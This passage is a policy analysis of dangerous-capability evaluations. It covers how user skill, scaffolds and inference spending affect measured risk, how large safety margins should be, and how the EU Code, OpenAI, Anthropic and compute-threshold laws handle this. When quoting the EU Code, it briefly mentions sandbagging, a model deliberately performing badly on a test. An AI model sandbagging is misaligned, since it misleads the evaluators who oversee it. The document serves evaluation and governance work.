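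In ordinary-use testing, evaluators run the model as most people will, in the product as sold, with simple requests and few attempts. The laboratory trial suggests that an expert's score is a poor guide to what most people can do. Ordinary-use tests need few enough resources to repeat for every release, and they detect the beginner's jump from 5% to 40% in the opening example, which worst-case tests miss. Unless the model is open-weight, the developer's monitoring may also catch people who put in far more effort. However, ordinary use changes as developers build better scaffolds into their products.

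In tiered reporting, evaluators publish the model's performance at several levels of user skill and spending. According to UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, malicious actors vary in their ability to apply elicitation techniques, their expertise in the subject and their access to computing. Testing three levels of each would take 27 combinations per task, so a realistic report would use a few typical profiles, such as a beginner with a subscription, a programmer with a public scaffold and $100, and a professional team. For the team, evaluators could borrow the definition that the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* applies to the theft of model weights: about ten experienced security professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

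The three designs can disagree about the same model. Here are invented success rates at writing an exploit:

| User effort | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| A one-line request | 5% | 30% |
| A week with a public scaffold | 20% | 33% |
| A month of expert work | 60% | 35% |

Suppose a model fails a worst-case test if it reaches 50% after evaluators add a 10-point margin, and fails an ordinary-use test if it reaches 25%. Model A fails the worst-case test, since it reaches 60% even without the margin, but passes the ordinary-use test. Model B passes the worst-case test, at 45% with the margin included, but fails the ordinary-use test.

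Tiered reporting shows the whole table, but it doesn't settle which model is worse. Take the earlier invented population, in which 9,000 would-be attackers can spend a day, 900 a week and 100 a month. If each attacks once, Model A gives

9,000 × 0.05 + 900 × 0.20 + 100 × 0.60 = 690

successes, and Model B gives 3,032. But if each success by the 100 does 500 times as much damage as any other, Model A causes about 30,600 units of harm and Model B about 20,500. To find what a release adds, the developer would also have to subtract the harm these people could do without it. Nobody has good figures for the number of attackers or the harm they would do.

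A company could also publish the whole table and then base its decision on whichever row looks most reassuring. Assessors can prevent this by setting a limit for each level of effort in advance and failing a model that exceeds any of them. With limits of 25% for a one-line request and 50% for a month of expert work, both models would fail. This rule is stricter than either test alone, and it is probably the best use of tiered reporting because nobody has to count attackers precisely.

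### How large a safety margin should be

A safety margin has to cover whatever the evaluators failed to draw out of the model, as well as whatever people will add before the next test. Let S be the measured success rate, u the allowance for missed performance, g the expected gain per month, and t the number of months until the developer can test again and act on the result. The model stays below a danger threshold D if

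S + u + gt < D.

The formula is simple, but u and g are hard to estimate. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute. In METR's 2024 experiment, a roughly tenfold increase was worth about 26 percentage points. If that rate holds, the improvements would be worth between

26 × log₁₀ 5 ≈ 18 and 26 × log₁₀ 20 ≈ 34

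points, so a developer would have to treat a model that scored 30% as if it could reach somewhere between 48% and 64%. METR's own work on scaffolding added only 8 points, however. The allowance also depends on how hard the evaluators have already tried, because gains from a good scaffold are already in S if they used one.

For SaferAI, an AI risk assessment organisation, researchers Eli and Joel extended the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues to forecast how the compute-equivalent gain from post-training enhancements grows over time. Their estimates were very rough, and they concluded that forecasters need new experiments because the existing data was insufficient.

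Eli and Joel wanted to learn how well enhancements combine. If two enhancements are each worth a fivefold increase in training compute and fix different failures, together they might be worth a 25-fold increase, or about 36 points at METR's rate. If they fix the same failures, the second adds nothing and the total stays at 18 points. Eli and Joel also wanted to measure gains directly on tests related to dangerous capabilities, since an average over other tasks could be misleading.

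UK AISI suggests a different way to use elicitation in forecasting, since what experts can get from today's model may indicate what a later model will do with less help. In the opening example, the expert's 40% would have been an accurate forecast of the new model's score. UK AISI calls this approach promising but unproven, and it could fail if training produces abilities that no scaffold had drawn out of earlier models.

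Companies and regulators have mostly avoided putting a number on the margin. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under its standard protections if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds. The EU Code requires a margin that is "appropriate" for the risk and accounts for improvements after the test, under-elicitation, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. Developers that sign it must describe their margins to the EU's AI Office. Considering past accuracy is useful because a developer that has repeatedly underestimated its models by 10 points has reason to add at least 10 points.

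Another approach is to require evidence that the model is below the threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September. Acting on doubt avoids choosing a number, but someone still has to decide how much doubt is enough. Failed attempts can't completely rule out a capability, so a strict version of this rule would treat nearly every model as above the threshold.

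### When the weights are public

If a developer keeps control of a model, the safety margin has to last only until the next test, because the developer can then add safeguards or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, people can keep improving the model for as long as they like, so there is no obvious limit on how long the margin must last.

Suppose, to use an invented rate, that each year's enhancements improve a given model as much as doubling its training compute would. At METR's figure of 26 points per tenfold increase in compute, that is about 8 points a year. A developer that retests after six months needs a margin of about 4 points for later gains, but one that wants its open-weight model to stay below the threshold for five years needs a margin of 39 points, which very few useful models would have.

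One argument for a shorter period is that an old open-weight model adds danger only while it is the easiest route to the result. If a better model becomes free to download after a year, later improvements to the old one don't lower C₀ (the effort an attacker needs without the new release). But this argument relies on someone else making a dangerous release, and every developer could use the same excuse. An older model may also remain the easiest route for people who can't afford the hardware to run its successors.

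The EU Code applies similar reasoning to theft. Its signatories don't have to apply its security measures to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This makes sense if a thief would gain nothing over someone who used the public model. But the two models should be compared after elicitation, because the secret one might improve much more with fine-tuning or a good scaffold.

Developers can test for some of this before release by fine-tuning the model as an attacker would, but they can't test with techniques that don't exist yet. This is a reason to release the weights in stages, starting with vetted users, which the Code lists as one possible safeguard.

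People who download a model still have to pay to run it. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord argues that open-weight models will matter somewhat less if more of their performance comes from inference compute. Someone with the weights but little money would get only the weaker performance that a small amount of compute allows. This is somewhat reassuring about individuals, but much less so about governments and rich criminal groups, and the price of computing keeps falling.

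### What the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks from the most advanced capabilities. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test such models.

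Signatories must test with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their techniques must "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. The Code's examples include changing the inference compute, scaffolding and tools, and fine-tuning the model. Two further duties apply directly to user effort. Signatories must at least

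- "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario"
- "match the expected use context", for example by using equivalent scaffolding and tools.

The Code therefore requires both worst-case and ordinary-use testing. Its weakness is that signatories write their own risk scenarios. If a developer's scenario involves a lone beginner, its testing has to match only a beginner's skill, although the general duty to use state-of-the-art methods should prevent a very weak test.

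The Code also says that test teams need enough computing for long and repeated runs, and enough engineers to fix bugs and refusals that would lower the scores. It suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. That is twice the two weeks the expert spent on the scaffold in the opening example, but it also has to cover designing, running and analysing the tests.

The Code accounts for the number of people who could use a capability mainly in its definitions of risk. For both cyberattacks and weapons such as biological ones, the risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes the number, capacity and motivation of those actors. Signatories must still define their risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, though they may add other measures. They may run human trials but don't have to.

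Under the Code, developers must also tell the AI Office how they elicited the model's capabilities and how scores compare across test settings. A developer could meet this duty with a full table of skill and spending levels, but the Code doesn't require one. Requiring a few standard levels would be a small change and would make different companies' results much easier to compare.

### What the companies do

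OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is close to worst-case testing. OpenAI aims to estimate the full capability that the attacker in its threat model could extract, so it tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the highest settings and the best available scaffolds. Evaluators are supposed to match their effort to the access attackers will have, for instance by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

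User effort also affects the framework's danger thresholds. A model reaches the High level for biology if it helps "novice" actors meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 did. This fixed baseline catches small savings in effort that add up, but it doesn't measure how much the latest release adds to last year's models, and a model may count as High even if users could already get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI partly accounts for this by allowing itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk and announces the change. These rules may soon change, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was preparing another version of the framework in August.

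The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bases its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons on who could use the model, so two of them are effectively rows of a tiered report. One covers models that give significant help with known types of weapon to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The other covers new types of weapon, and depends on whether the model would let a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs do without the world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit. The baseline for this second threshold is the best AI models of 2023.

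Anthropic is much less definite about tests. It says it can't yet specify in detail in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and it wants developers to make a strong argument for safety instead. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy tied levels of capability to required safeguards and committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put them in place. The newer approach lets Anthropic respond to better scaffolds but gives outsiders less to check.

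Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what companies reported doing with particular models:

| Company and model | Attempts and computing | Scaffolds and tools | Changes to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Five attempts on a long virology test; flexible token limits in cyber tests | Used in cyber and weapons-related tests | A version without refusals in weapons-related tests |
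| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Twelve attempts in cyber tests | Tools in cyber tests; scaffolds "where relevant" | Versions without refusals, in unspecified tests |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests | Used in cyber tests; scaffolds also in AI research and deception tests | None listed |

Google DeepMind also reported dividing time on AI research tasks into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Both total about 32 hours, so comparing them shows whether a user with a fixed amount of time should make many short attempts or a few long ones.

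The number of attempts can greatly change the result. A model with a 2% chance of solving each task on each independent attempt would solve about 22% of tasks at least once in 12 attempts and about 64% in 50. Two careful companies could therefore publish very different scores for equally capable models, so pass@k figures mean little unless k is reported.

The Future of Life Institute found no mention of elicitation for models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Those companies may have done some without reporting it. But Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models, so the effort users make after release matters more for them than for most of the others.

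### Laws that sort models by training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of advanced models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Such laws rely on the training view, since they treat the amount of computation used in training as a good guide to how dangerous a model might be. The thresholds only determine which developers have extra duties, so the laws don't imply that every model above them is dangerous.

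Training compute is a practical criterion because developers can estimate it before training starts, and regulators can use it to decide who must test for dangerous capabilities without requiring such a test first. No similar figure exists for user effort, which depends on people the developer doesn't know.

According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether the EU designates it as posing systemic risk. A capable agent could therefore face the extra duties even if its training compute fell below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

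The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter worried that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover too many models. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they said they had expected the duties to apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They suggested raising it, letting developers contest the presumption, or exploring thresholds based on capability.

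Ord objects that a compute threshold can miss dangerous models. If users can make a model much more capable by spending more on inference, a developer could stay below the threshold and still sell access to a capability the law was meant to cover. Ord also describes how developers can use inference during training, by having a model reason at length to produce good answers and then training the next model to give similar answers directly. Repeating this could produce much better models of about the same size, and a law that counts only the final training run would miss most of the computing.

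### A reply from MIRI's fellowship

The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Ord's argument is therefore a serious problem for the agreement. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested the argument during a fellowship with the team, in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. The paper's conclusions don't necessarily reflect MIRI's views.

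Ruiloba Portilla compared public test results for models with different amounts of training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the best models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens over the whole test, while the best trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of only about 14. Both factors are below the 32 that the older rule for exchanging training and inference gives.

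Ord worried that inference might make a 10²⁴ model perform like one trained with 10²⁷ operations. If each tenfold increase in training costs 14 to 25 times as many tokens, a thousandfold increase costs between

14³ ≈ 2,700 and 25³ ≈ 15,600

times as many, for every use. That would put the capability out of reach for most users, though perhaps not for a government with one important target.

Extra inference may also stop making up for less training long before then. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens in every period, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, and its score on SciCode, a scientific programming test, rose about five times as fast with extra tokens. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more from them. The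 larger model tended to have the advantage on harder tests. If that holds for dangerous tasks, the harder the task, the less well inference can replace training.

The reply's main gap is that it leaves out repeated attempts, which can work well when results are easy to check, as with exploits. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges this, and also that the data is sparse, mostly covers science and other checkable tasks, and depends on estimates of training compute for most closed models. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of spending because smaller models usually cost less per token, so making up for less training may cost less than the counts suggest.

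Ruiloba Portilla takes Ord's other argument more seriously. The cost of running one set of tests fell by a median factor of 73 a year, though the estimates varied enormously. Developers are also training smaller models that are cheap to run. Both trends make it cheaper to produce good reasoning for training later models. The data can't show whether developers are repeating the cycle as Ord describes.

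This second argument shows that training compute can be a poor measure of training. The developer does the compute-intensive reasoning once and trains the result into the model, so users get the benefit without any effort. Because this measurement problem is different from users replacing training with their own effort, the argument doesn't support the view that user effort decides the risk.

### Proposals for reform

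Caparelli Piochi argues in *The Inference Gap* that regulators should treat inference settings as part of what determines a model's capability. A threshold on training compute can miss a capable model. For example, the open-weight reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 but took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly a third of the EU threshold. R1's developer had trained it to reason, however, so the example doesn't show that users could have got the same result by spending more on an ordinary model.

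Caparelli Piochi proposes three reforms, all of which the EU could add to the Code as technical annexes:

- Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget that a user can set for a single request.
- Evaluators would test dangerous capabilities at several budgets, up to the largest available.
- Developers would keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses and let auditors see them.

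Testing at several budgets is the most useful of these, because it would give regulators the spending part of a tiered report. A declared limit on each request is much weaker, because someone can send 1,000 requests at the limit. Caparelli Piochi also points out that a single agent task can involve hundreds of calls to the model. Evaluators would need a limit on spending per task that counts repeated attempts.

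For open-weight models, Caparelli Piochi would have developers disclose the budget in the documentation, but users can ignore it. The reforms also don't address distillation, and stored reasoning helps auditors only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. None of the reforms measures how much skill a user needs. A model that is dangerous only with a $10,000 budget and a model that is dangerous only when an expert uses it would both look safe at a beginner's settings, but a criminal gang with money and no expert could misuse only the first.

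Training compute is still a reasonable way to decide which models to test first, but exempting every model below a compute threshold would be a mistake. A short test of smaller models, using a good public scaffold and a realistic budget, could identify those that need the full assessment.

### When to test again

Retesting only after new training is the simplest rule, but it would leave some of the largest changes in risk untested, because C₀ can fall from three weeks to an afternoon without any change to the weights. Its advantage is that a developer always knows when it has trained a model, and so can't claim to have missed the trigger. A rule that required retesting when new outside scaffolds appear would make the developer responsible for watching what everyone else publishes.

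The EU Code goes further by requiring signatories to update their reports when they have reason to think that their case for a model's safety no longer holds. Such reasons include further post-training, new tools, more inference compute, changes in how people build the model into other systems, and any development that suggests the original assessment was materially inaccurate. A public scaffold that makes a model much better at writing exploits would seem to qualify, though the Code doesn't mention that case.

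Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but not if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have not changed". A developer could say that a model with the same weights has the same capabilities, even if scaffolds have improved. That reading fits badly with the Code's definition of elicitation, which aims at the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". The AI Office could settle this by stating that a better public scaffold counts as a change.

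OpenAI says it monitors elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed. It also reapplies its framework when it significantly changes how it offers a model, such as by allowing users to fine-tune it or releasing the weights. Anthropic promises a risk report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. It publishes an additional analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but doesn't commit to one when a better scaffold appears. A scaffold published just after one report might therefore not appear in Anthropic's analysis for six months.

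Between full assessments, developers could run a smaller check, retesting the model on a fixed set of dangerous tasks whenever a widely used scaffold or technique appears. Suppose a model scored 30%, the danger threshold is 50%, and the developer wants a margin of 15 points. The score plus the margin is 45%, so the model is acceptable. If a new public scaffold raises the score to 38%, the total becomes 53%, and the developer should run the full assessment again. The developer would only need to record smaller improvements, but should add them up from the original score, since several small gains could together push the total past the threshold.

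Because C₀ depends on the easiest route available, it would usually be enough to retest the strongest models that people can buy and the strongest they can download, along with any cheaper ones that work unusually well with the new scaffold. If people buy access to the model, the developer could respond to a bad result by tightening its monitoring or limiting access. For an open-weight model, the result would come too late to change the release, but defenders could still use it to decide which software to fix first. The original developer may have little reason to keep testing a model it no longer sells, so a public body such as AISI is better placed to do it.
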